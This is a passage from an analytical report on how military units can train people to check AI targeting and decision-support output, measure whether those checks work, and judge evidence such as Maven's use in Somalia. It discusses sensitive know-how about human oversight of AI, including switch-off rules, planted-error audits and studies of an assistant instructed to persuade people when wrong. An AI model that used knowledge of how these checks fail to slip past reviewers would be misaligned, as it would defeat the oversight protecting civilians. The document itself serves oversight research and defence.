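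A delay is useful if someone can learn something during it and it will still be possible to act afterwards. The captain of the *Vincennes* had permission to engage at 20 miles if the aircraft ignored warnings. He held off because the ship's electronic warfare equipment had not confirmed the threat, and decided to fire when the aircraft was about 9 miles away. The delay was sensible and gained two or three minutes, but the captain was also fighting the gunboats, and nobody used the time to check the height reading. Whoever orders a delay should say what question needs answering, who will answer it and when the wait ends. For example, a commander could say, "Before the aircraft reaches 12 miles, look at the height read-out and tell me whether it is climbing."

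Another source is worth consulting if it is independent, can answer in time, and could change the decision. In the earlier disagreement, the system has a 69 percent chance of being right. Suppose the commander needs 83 percent to fire. A third source that is right 80 percent of the time would raise the figure to 90 percent if it agreed with the system and lower it to 36 percent if it did not, so its answer would determine whether the commander fires. A source that is right only 60 percent of the time would move the figure to 77 or 60 percent. The commander would hold fire in either case, so there is no point in waiting for it. Several weak sources could still be as informative together as one strong source if their errors were independent.

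Passing the decision up makes sense when a superior has information, authority or resources that the checker lacks. A higher headquarters may know that a friendly patrol is in the area, or be able to move a drone. It should also decide when the facts are clear but people disagree about how much risk to civilians is acceptable, because an analyst has no authority to settle that. Passing the decision up is a poor choice when the superior has only the same screen and less time to study it. The captain of the *Vincennes* asked for permission to engage and received it, but his superior's approval did not correct the mistaken identification.

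A request for permission to strike has to include any doubts about the target, so that the superior can weigh them. An example is "Possible launcher, 69 percent, analyst thinks it is a truck, no view of the rear." If the message is only "Launcher, request permission to strike," the superior may approve the strike without knowing that anyone objected.

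## Training people to check AI output

An analyst who tells a superior "69 percent, and I think it is a truck" has already noticed a possible error, checked it in the time available and decided to disagree openly. A general awareness that AI makes mistakes is poor preparation for this. After training, a person should be able to do five things, and an instructor can test each of them:

- Say when this particular system fails. The instructor shows 20 images without the system's labels, and the trainee marks those it will probably get wrong.
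- Form a view before seeing the advice. The trainee writes it down, and the instructor later counts how often the advice changed it for the better or the worse.
- Run a check within a set time, such as finding the date of the newest image in 15 seconds.
- Reject advice in front of a superior. Someone plays a colonel who wants the target approved, and the trainee has to state the objection and the evidence for it.
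- Work without the system, by identifying vehicles or drafting an order with the software switched off.

The fourth ability, acting on a detected error, is easy to leave out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and then acting on the difference. A trainee who spots an error but says nothing meets only half of that definition. The experiments below deal mainly with the first three abilities, and none tested trainees in front of an impatient senior officer.

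### Practice with failures

Psychologists in Berlin tested whether people check a system better after they have seen it fail. Engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, software raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. They also had two other small tasks.

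In the laboratory's first study, all the students heard that the software could be wrong, but only some encountered false diagnoses during training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports that those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only heard the warning. However, when the software reported no fault, they did not look at the system's data any more often than the other students did.

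Bahner and colleagues then studied the opposite failure, missed faults, with 24 students, one of whom they later excluded. During training, the software missed 2 of 10 faults for half the students and none for the others, and every diagnosis it gave was correct. In the 100-minute test that followed, it missed two faults and then gave a false diagnosis.

| Measure | Met missed faults in training | Only warned |
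|---|---|---|
| Clicks on system data per minute, with no alarm | 19 | 14 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |
| Relevant data checked before a repair | About 60% | About 60% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with faults that the software missed made students much better at noticing the first missed fault, but did not change how they checked a diagnosis. A targeting course that contains only mislabelled trucks may therefore do little for an operator whose software overlooks a launcher. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the software performs. The students who had only heard the warning caught up after a single missed fault, so one such miss during training may be enough to teach the lesson.

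In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 88 students. The software gave half of them a false diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, after 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, it gave everyone a false one. Of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure, 2 accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with 9 of the other 44. The early failure also lowered their trust, which recovered slowly but stayed slightly below the other group's. Only 11 students in total accepted the final false diagnosis, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

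Five of those 11 students had looked at all the data they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. When the researchers questioned them, four of the five seemed to have taken in little of it. Training people to open the right image may therefore not be enough. An instructor can ask trainees to say what the image shows before they decide, and count the check as done only if they describe it correctly.

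Practice helped the students in the Berlin experiments, but it did not prevent automation bias, since some who had practiced still accepted the false diagnosis. The results are therefore compatible with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, even in experts. The students took the test on the same day as their practice with the software, so the experiments don't show whether the benefit lasts until an operator's sixth month with a reliable system, which matters more to a military unit.

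### Why general AI literacy may not be enough

A general course explains what language models are, why they produce made-up information and why users should evaluate the output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately added errors to three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who received the unaltered recommendations.

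The trial had no untrained doctors, so the training may have helped, but it evidently did not fully protect them from bad advice. The trial also had no group working without AI advice, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did include a comparison group of medical students who saw no AI explanations. Students who saw misleading explanations were less accurate than that group, while correct explanations did not significantly help.

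Doctors trained to use AI could still benefit from on-screen cues about its reliability. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked on six cases, three of which included wrong AI advice. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy and a traffic light showing how three other models rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

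People who are skilled at a task are somewhat less likely to be misled by wrong AI advice about it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on questions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors answered wrongly 66 percent of the time and the public 76 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice they believed came from a new AI product. Wrong advice cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. An army that assigns veterans to check AI output can expect fewer errors, but still many if the veterans trust the system.

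What a general course lacks is knowledge of where one particular system goes wrong. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two numbers for choosing which failures to teach:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern / right answers that fit it

Suppose software labels 2,000 vehicles and gets 100 wrong. Dust obscured 200 of the vehicles, and the software got 40 of those wrong. "Dust" is well worth teaching because it has a coverage of 40 percent (40 of the 100 errors) and an error ratio of 40 wrong labels to 160 right ones, or 0.25, which means that one label in five is wrong. "Vehicles in general" covers every error, but its ratio is only about 0.05, so teaching it would amount to telling trainees to always be careful. "Fuel tankers beside grey sheds"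 might have a ratio of 3 but cover only three errors, and trainees can't remember dozens of rules that narrow.

Stringham and colleagues taught such patterns to 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Before and after the lesson, participants judged whether they should use an older chatbot for each of 20 questions. Eighteen of them became better at predicting when the chatbot would fail. Accuracy rose from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied rules to questions that the rules did not fit. The study had no untaught group and used the same questions both times, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

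An earlier study with the same kind of lesson found that people did not get more answers right when they worked with the chatbot. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may correctly reject the AI's answer and still not find the right one. This is a good reason to teach the task and the system's failures together. For example, an analyst who knows that the software confuses launchers with cranes must also be able to recognise a crane.

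Failure patterns also go out of date. On school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5, covering 38 percent of its errors, but only one for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11 percent. Instructors may have fewer simple rules to teach as models improve. The lesson on failures should therefore be short enough to rewrite and repeat whenever the supplier changes the model.

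### Training that only breeds suspicion

Training that makes people reject more AI advice indiscriminately causes more errors than it prevents when the advice is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75 percent of the time. In every 100 decisions, they rejected about 21 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, and accepted 15 wrong ones, so they were already making more false rejections than false acceptances. If a lecture made them reject more advice without helping them tell good from bad, about three of every four extra rejections would be mistakes.

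Training people to spot fake images has sometimes made them more suspicious of real ones. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, training raised people's accuracy on artificial faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it by 5 points on real faces. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) suggests that repeated exposure to lists of flaws was one possible reason. The brief tips it tested focused on a few reliable signs, and they improved detection without making people more suspicious of real images.

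The most relevant test involved 32 US government intelligence analysts. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and then judged another 40. Half the analysts saw the two sets of images in the opposite order. The lesson used 50 fake images and 7 real ones, including some with ordinary camera and compression flaws, so that analysts would not treat every flaw as proof of a fake.

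Kamali and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points and accuracy on real images by 14. Those figures are probably too high, because they come from a regression term that, with this design, mainly reflects whether one set of images was easier than the other. Comparing accuracy on the same images before and after the lesson gives smaller gains. Calculated from the paper's coefficients, accuracy rose from 72 to 78 percent on one set and from 68 to 73 percent on the other. The average gain was about 8 points on fake images and 3 on real ones.

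The lesson still seems to have worked. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages over both orders, found that analysts became better at telling real images from fake ones (p = 0.003), with no significant shift towards calling more images fake. But they had unlimited time, half the images were fake, and the second test came straight after the lesson. The result may not apply to an analyst who has 30 seconds and sees one fake in a thousand images.

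General lessons can help too. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a short workshop led middle-school students to ask a chatbot more follow-up questions, but did little to help them tell good prompts from vague ones. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some of their 3,208 American participants that chatbots can be set up to persuade and may present facts selectively. The warning roughly halved how far a chatbot shifted people's political views, without significantly lowering their trust in generative AI. This is good evidence that a warning can help against a system trying to persuade, but it doesn't show that people still accepted what was true, as an analyst must with a system that is mostly right.

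In the Army test described earlier, Cohen and colleagues also found that training in critical thinking did not lower officers' confidence in their assessments or make them over-sensitive to new information. This is encouraging, but the test did not involve AI, so it is only indirect evidence about training people to check AI output.

### A worked exercise

The following exercise combines practice with failures, a time limit and immediate feedback. The numbers are invented for illustration.

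The instructor collects 100 old recommendations, of which 80 are now known to be right and 20 wrong. The wrong ones include some based on outdated records, misread images and decoys. Some of the right ones should look odd, such as one that identifies a real launcher parked beside a school bus, or trainees will learn to reject whatever looks unusual.

Each case takes a minute:

1. The trainee sees the picture alone for 10 seconds and records a first view.
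2. The system's recommendation appears. The trainee has 35 seconds to open the evidence and accept or reject the recommendation.
3. The screen shows the right answer for 15 seconds, along with the piece of evidence that would have settled it.

Trainees need to be told the correct answer after every case. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the accurate assistant 67 percent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 percent. Those who did not learn it followed the inaccurate assistant 48 percent of the time and the accurate one 38 percent, so experience without feedback did not teach them which assistant to trust.

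Feedback did not work for everyone. In the first of the four experiments, with 123 psychology students, the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 percent of people on a fifth question. The researchers chose a question each person was unsure about and told the model to argue as persuasively as it could. Most systems that soldiers use are not designed to mislead them, but five cases are probably still too few, and trainees need practice on the questions they find hard.

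Here are results for two imaginary trainees. The last two rows use the illustrative losses from earlier sections of 20 units for refusing good advice and either 100 units or 1 unit for following bad advice.

| Result | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted, out of 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Right recommendations rejected, out of 80 | 2 | 36 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 84 | 62 |
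| Cases in which the trainee opened the evidence | 31 | 96 |
| Total loss if each case were a strike | 1,440 | 920 |
| Total loss if each case only sent a drone | 54 | 722 |

Trainee A is too trusting and Trainee B too suspicious. A made many more correct decisions, but someone who accepted all 100 recommendations without checking them would get 80 right. B would do less damage than A if the recommendations were for strikes, despite making more mistakes, but would waste far more if they were only for sending a drone to look. A single overall mark would hide these differences.

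The two trainees are in fact about equally good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Kamali and colleagues use a standard pair of measures that separates this ability from a person's general leaning. Applied to this exercise, they are

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

c = −½ × [z(share of wrong advice rejected) + z(share of right advice rejected)]

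Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination. The value of c is positive for a trainee who leans towards accepting advice and negative for one who leans towards rejecting it. For A, who rejected 30 percent of the wrong advice and 2.5 percent of the right advice, d′ is −0.52 + 1.96, or about 1.4. For B, who rejected 90 percent of the wrong advice and 45 percent of the right advice, it is 1.28 + 0.13, also about 1.4. The value of c is 1.2 for A and −0.6 for B.

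They therefore need different practice. Suppose the log shows that A never opened the evidence in 11 of the 14 false acceptances. A should practice one quick check, such as reading the image's date, until it takes less than ten seconds, and type in the date each time. In the other 3, A opened the evidence but missed the problem, so the instructor should go through those cases with A and ask what each picture shows.

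B opens nearly everything, but in 24 of the 36 false rejections B ran out of time and rejected the recommendation to be safe. B should practise choosing the one check that matters most, and should give a specific objection for every rejection, such as "the picture is from 2019" rather than "I don't trust it". B's next set should contain many correct recommendations that look odd.

Both trainees then repeat the exercise with new cases. Small changes in their scores mean little, because someone who catches half of all wrong recommendations on average will score from 6 to 14 out of 20 about 96 percent of the time.

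The exercise has one misleading feature, which is that a fifth of the advice is wrong. If the real system errs twice in 100 recommendations, trainees should know that, and one later session should use the real rate. With two errors, nobody can reliably score a trainee's false acceptances. The instructor can instead see whether the trainee is still opening the evidence at the 90th case. (Units can also plant errors in live work, which raises other problems.)

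### What each person needs

A soldier at a screen, a staff officer and a commander see different AI output and have different amounts of time to check it, so one course will not suit all three.

| Person | What to practise most | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier at a screen | Recognising this system's usual failures and making one or two checks in seconds | The timed exercise above |
| Staff officer | Tracing claims to their sources and noticing what a draft leaves out | A draft order with ten planted errors, including a missing airspace closure |
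| Commander | Asking what nobody has checked, and deciding how sure is sure enough | A strike request in which a junior analyst has a doubt but doesn't volunteer it |

The staff officer's test should include omissions because people can find a wrong unit name by reading carefully, but they find a missing constraint only if they already know it should be there. The four questions and the premortem are useful for finding omissions.

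Commanders seldom need to operate the software, but they do need to have tried it, or they may not understand why an analyst asks for two more minutes to check a recommendation. The commander's test also trains the analyst. The commander passes by asking for objections, and the analyst passes by stating any doubts, even if the commander looks impatient. It is best for real teams to train together, because analysts who practise this only with instructors who reward disagreement may still keep quiet in front of their own colonel.

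The 2023 political declaration calls for training in general terms. CSET goes further and recommends that anyone who uses a decision-support system in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role, and that units using these systems be certified regularly. Such an examination should have a time limit, use the same software version as the unit, and report separately how often people accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones.

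The number of people who complete an armed force's AI course is weak evidence that they can check AI output. Scores from before and after the course would be better, and a comparison with a similar group who had not yet taken it would be better still. The analysts' image test meets part of this standard, but the West Point comparison does not, since it had no untrained cadets. Neither measured how well people checked a military recommendation several months later.

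### Keeping the ability to work without AI

People can check a plan more easily if they could have written it themselves. When AI drafts most plans, staff officers get less practice at writing them, and in time may become worse at checking them too. They would also struggle to plan if jamming or a cyberattack cut off the software.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that automated different amounts of a supervisory control task. People performed better with an aid than without one, but those who had used the most automated aid had problems when they had to return to manual work. If this can happen in a short experiment, it could well happen to a staff that uses AI every day for two years, although nobody can estimate the size of the loss from a laboratory task.

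Medicine has the same concern. An editorial described by BMJ Group warns that students and trainee doctors may hand over their reasoning to AI and come to trust it uncritically. The editorial is an argument, not a study, but trainees do face a different risk from experienced staff. The section chiefs at Fort Polk, who caught phase lines in the wrong order, had presumably learned to write orders before they had AI. A lieutenant who has only ever corrected AI drafts has not learned that skill in the first place, and may also pick up the software's mistakes as normal practice.

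New staff should therefore learn the task by hand first, as participants did in the Berlin experiments. In the study by Reichenbach and colleagues, students spent about four hours learning to find faults themselves, and had to pass a 45-minute test the next day before they could use the software in the experiment.

Experienced staff need to keep practising. If a headquarters produces one order a week and writes every eighth order without AI, an officer on a two-year posting will get 13 rounds of practice. This practice takes time, so the staff should focus on the skills that checking depends on, such as estimating how long a march will take, matching weapons to targets and working out what the enemy might do. They gain little from practising how to format an order by hand.

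After each of these rounds, the staff can run the software on the same problem and compare the two orders. Someone should record how long the manual version took and how many errors it contained. If a march table that took 40 minutes in January takes 90 in June, the staff needs to practise more often.

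## Organising checks in a unit and measuring whether they work

A well-trained analyst may still skip a check because someone else seems to be doing it. For example, the analyst and the intelligence officer might each assume that the other has looked at the date of an image. A unit can prevent this by deciding before an operation who checks what. It can then measure how many errors those checks catch.

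### What to settle before an operation

CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context their staff may use a decision-support system, and prepare staff to adjust its settings as conditions and acceptable risk change. For example, a commander might let software propose targets in open desert, but let it suggest only where to send a drone once the fighting reaches a town. Scenes in a town are more likely to differ from the software's training images, and a mistake there is more likely to kill civilians.

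The night shift also needs to know which check each output requires, who performs it, who may stop an action, what to do when time runs out, and when to switch the system off. This can fit on one page. The example below is for an invented battalion command post with five people on shift: a battle captain who runs it, an intelligence officer, two analysts and an air-defence operator.

| | Strike recommendation | Summary of intelligence reports | Alert of an incoming drone |
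|---|---|---|---|
| Check | Read the image's date, then find the target in a newer picture | Open the report behind each claim that could change today's plan | Look at a second sensor |
| Who checks | Analyst 1 (3 minutes), then the intelligence officer (1 minute) | Analyst 2 (30 minutes) | Air-defence operator (10 seconds) |
| Who may stop the action | Anyone on shift | Intelligence officer | Battle captain only |
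| If time runs out | Don't strike; keep watching | Brief it, but name the unchecked claims | Take cover; fire only if the airspace is closed to friendly aircraft |
| Switch off when | 3 of the last 50 recommendations were wrong, or dust hides the ground | Two claims in a day appear in no report | Someone is ready to watch the radar by hand |

When there is no time to check a recommendation, the right response depends on which mistake would be worse. A crew holds fire because an unchecked strike may kill the wrong people. After a drone warning, everyone takes cover first and checks afterwards, because a false alarm wastes a minute, while a real drone could destroy the command post.

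The same reasoning applies to who may stop an action. If an analyst sees a child near the target a minute before the weapon's release, there is no time to persuade two superiors. Anyone on shift can therefore stop a strike with one agreed word, and only the commander can restart it. Some stops will be mistaken, and a launcher will get away. But mistakenly cancelling a drone alert could get the whole shift killed, so only the battle captain may cancel one.

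The page should also set a workload limit. Analyst 1 takes three minutes to check each strike recommendation, so 12 an hour take 36 minutes and 20 take the whole hour. At 20, the analyst will probably start to shorten the checks without telling anyone. The commander could set a limit of 15 an hour and make the rest wait.

### When to switch the system off

A rule for switching off the software has to trigger when the system is failing, but not every time a few errors occur by chance. If the software is normally wrong 2 percent of the time, about 8 percent of batches of 50 recommendations will contain three or more errors by chance. If the error rate rises to 10 percent, 89 percent of batches will.

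But the staff can count only the errors they notice. If they catch 60 percent of them, the rule will detect the rise to 10 percent in only 58 percent of batches. The post should therefore switch the software off whenever conditions known to cause errors arise, such as dust, and retest it whenever the supplier replaces the model. The post also needs a manual method ready, with a lower limit on targets, because people working by hand might manage only five an hour.

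CSET also recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer, who passes on new information about the system, records its flaws and its users' mistakes, and reports incidents to a higher authority. In a five-person command post, this would be a part-time duty. It should not go to anyone who is judged by the number of targets they produce.

### Whether a person's approval is a real safeguard

On 16 September 2026, five witnesses appeared at a hearing on military AI before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. The Commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the armed forces. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster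 than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. Human Rights Watch had already proposed, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting.

One critic, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026) that people tend to accept AI recommendations without corroborating them. Her claim is too general, since Israeli personnel and Australian trainees discounted machine advice in experiments. However, neither group was working through a long list of targets.

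The military answers that commanders decide, and it had said so months before the hearing. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes a statement by Admiral Cooper: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." President Trump told Time magazine in April that a human would always make lethal decisions, as Good Morning America reported.

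Both sides can be right, because Cooper's statement is about who has authority and the witnesses doubted that authority is enough.

An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) shares the critics' doubts about last-second approval. It describes a person who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what a system has already detected and classified. The article argues that this person's click may reassure the public but may also become a ritual. Unlike the critics, it suggests that the human judgment may lie in the limits a commander sets beforehand, such as the area, the kind of target, the confidence threshold and the procedure for aborting. Such limits are useful, but they would still allow a strike on a school that a database wrongly lists as a naval facility.

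Three House members from both parties introduced a bill in July that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This goes further than requiring approval, but the outdated database in the Minab case would count as a non-AI source, so the bill would also need to require that the source be independent.

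Evidence could settle much of the argument over whether human approval is a real safeguard. Suppose reviewers see 1,000 recommendations, and a later investigation with better information finds that 50 were wrong. If the reviewers rejected 35 of the 50 wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones, their approval was a real safeguard. If they rejected only 1 of the 50 and 19 of the 950, they rejected both kinds at the same rate, 2 percent, and their approval did not help separate wrong recommendations from right ones. Investigators should also compare busy days with quiet ones, because reviewers might catch 35 of 50 errors when they handle ten targets an hour but only 5 of 50 when they handle forty. Both sides would then be partly right, and the remedy would be to limit the number of targets reviewers handle per hour.

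The investigation should cover people and software together, since the harm comes from what they do in combination, as Opinio Juris argues.

### Four measures of checking

A unit can't wait for a national investigation, but it can keep four measures of its own.

The most direct measure of whether checks work is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Someone who knows the right answers puts wrong recommendations into the work and counts how many the reviewers reject. The number of planted errors has to be fairly large. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the score is 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 48 to 85 percent.

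Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of the real errors that got through:

real errors in total ≈ real errors caught / share of planted errors caught

If the staff caught 12 real errors in a month and 60 percent of the planted ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, of which they missed about 8. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, so an instructor who plants obvious mistakes will make the unit look much safer than it is.

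A unit can catch every planted error by refusing every recommendation, so it also needs to measure the share of sound recommendations it refuses. To do this, someone has to review the refused recommendations once more is known. Many can never be resolved, for instance when a vehicle has driven away, and the unit should count these separately instead of assuming that the refusal was right.

The time spent on checks is simple to record, but it is easily misread, as the signs of collapsed checking showed. The useful figure is how long the evidence was open on the screen for each type of case.

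The fourth measure is the number of near misses reported. A near miss is a wrong output that passed at least one check before someone stopped it, as with the Chinese ship. If reports rise from three in January to nine in February, the checks may have got worse, or people may have become more willing to admit mistakes. Planted errors can help show which. Suppose ten planted errors get past the first reviewer, a later reviewer stops eight, and only two of those eight are logged. People are reporting about a quarter of near misses, so the three reported in January may mean there were about twelve. Staff will report even fewer if reports lead to punishment.

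### Why a low rejection rate proves nothing

Reviewers who reject very few recommendations may be using an excellent system, or may have stopped checking. Here are three imaginary units, each of which received 1,000 recommendations and rejected 2 percent of them:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations received | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 18 | 10 | 0 |
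| Right ones rejected | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 2 | 90 | 20 |

Unit B accepted 45 times as many wrong recommendations as Unit A, although both had the same rejection rate. In the symbols of the net-value formula, that rate is p·d + (1−p)·f, so it depends on how often the system is wrong, how well people catch its errors and how often they refuse good advice. Even if the Pentagon published the share of Maven's recommendations that its staff rejected in Iran, that figure alone would not show whether the checks had worked. A high rate would not show that they had, since Unit C could double its rejections by refusing 20 more good recommendations.

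### Measuring people over months

All these figures can change as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi propose a way to measure this change, developed mainly for doctors. They compare four groups at the same moment. The example below uses invented scores for four groups of analysts in the twelfth week of a trial.

| Analysts in week 12 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the software | 80% |
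| Have it for the first time | 88% |
| Have had it since week 1 | 83% |
| Had it until now, then lost it | 74% |

The immediate effect is how much the software changes a newcomer's performance, 88 − 80 = 8 points. The habituation effect is the further change once people are used to it, 83 − 88 = −5 points. The two add up to the global effect of 3 points, which is what an army would gain by giving everyone the software permanently. The skilling effect is the change in how well people perform without the software after getting used to it, 74 − 80 = −6 points. An army that ran only a two-day trial would see the gain of 8 points and might expect it to last.

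Wang and Baiocchi get all four groups by using a design they call a stepped double wedge. They randomly assign some people to have the software throughout and some never to have it. The rest gain or lose it at different, randomly chosen times. The software can keep running in the background for people who can't see it, so the researchers still know what it would have recommended.

A simpler design shows or hides the advice at random for each case, but everyone then gets used to the software, which can affect their decisions even when the advice is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives biased results if people gradually become too trusting, grow tired of alerts or learn when to rely on the system.

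Their method assumes that the software stays the same during the trial and that one person's use of it does not affect anyone else's decisions. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a command post, where suppliers update models and analysts sit next to each other. An army could partly solve this by assigning whole headquarters to each group and freezing the software during the trial, but it would need dozens of headquarters. A single battalion could run a cruder test by planting new errors in an exercise every three months and comparing its analysts' scores. The battalion would learn whether checking was getting worse, but not whether the software was the cause.

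### Planting errors in live operations

The weakness of exercises is that people know they are in one. Planting errors in real work would better show how people normally check. Airport security does this by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, but a screener who mistakes one for a real weapon delays a passenger at worst. The risk is greater in a targeting cell, where a planted error might lead to a strike.

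A unit would plan to withdraw any planted error that its reviewers missed. Suppose 50 units each plant five false targets a week, reviewers miss 40 percent of them, and one withdrawal in 1,000 fails. In a year, the units would plant 13,000 false targets and have to withdraw 5,200, and about five of those withdrawals would fail. Another headquarters may also copy a false target into its own database before anyone deletes the original.

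Planted errors can also do harm when everything goes to plan. They take reviewers' time away from real targets. An analyst who sees a school inside a target area may think "this must be the test" and raise it less urgently. If commanders use the scores to punish people, analysts will look for signs that a case was planted instead of for errors.

No one should plant a false target in a queue that leads to a weapon. A unit could instead set up a separate queue that looks the same but has no connection to the strike system, fill it with a mix of old and planted cases, and have each analyst work through it for 20 minutes on some shifts. It could also plant errors in live outputs where a mistake would do little harm, such as a suggestion to point a drone at an empty road, provided that someone on shift knows about each error and can cancel it. For real strike recommendations, a second team can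 check a random sample of approved targets, using sources the first team did not have. This is safe but slow to produce evidence, because if 1 in 50 approved targets is wrong, a sample of 100 will contain only about two errors. Finding even one before the strike would still be worth the effort.

### US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Measures inside a unit show whether people catch errors. They don't show whether fewer civilians die, and the one public comparison that bears on this comes from Somalia. According to Shabibi, whose investigation for Airwars draws partly on Katrina Manson's book about Project Maven, the software arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version published by The Intercept, gives the figures for the two years on either side:

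| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the additional strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is based on about 9 such strikes before and about 31 after, so few that chance could explain it.

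Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have led to more strikes and deaths without any AI. Maven could also have led to more strikes, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster.

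Nobody can separate these causes by comparing the totals. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike to 0.60, 153 strikes would have killed about 92 people, and Maven would have saved 13. If the rules alone would have raised the rate only to 0.45, the strikes would have killed about 69 people, and Maven would have added 10 deaths. The Airwars figures are consistent with both possibilities. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is therefore justified in finding no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the headline suggests that AI caused the rise, which the figures can't establish. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but these figures don't support that either.

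Better records could narrow this down. If investigators knew which strikes had used Maven, they could compare them with strikes made without it in the same months and under the same rules. That information is classified, and the US military may not always have it. When asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon said it was not possible to determine whether AI had played a part, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*.

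Even knowing that Maven was involved in a strike may not be enough to judge how well people checked its output. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that the military's observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. It is not publicly known whether anyone had time to find out who was in the vehicle, and the Pentagon never released the results of its second review.

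The two sides also disagree on the number of dead. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command, which runs the strikes in Somalia, had acknowledged only two civilian casualties there in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. By that count, there would be 0 deaths before Maven and 2 after, instead of 25 and 79. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

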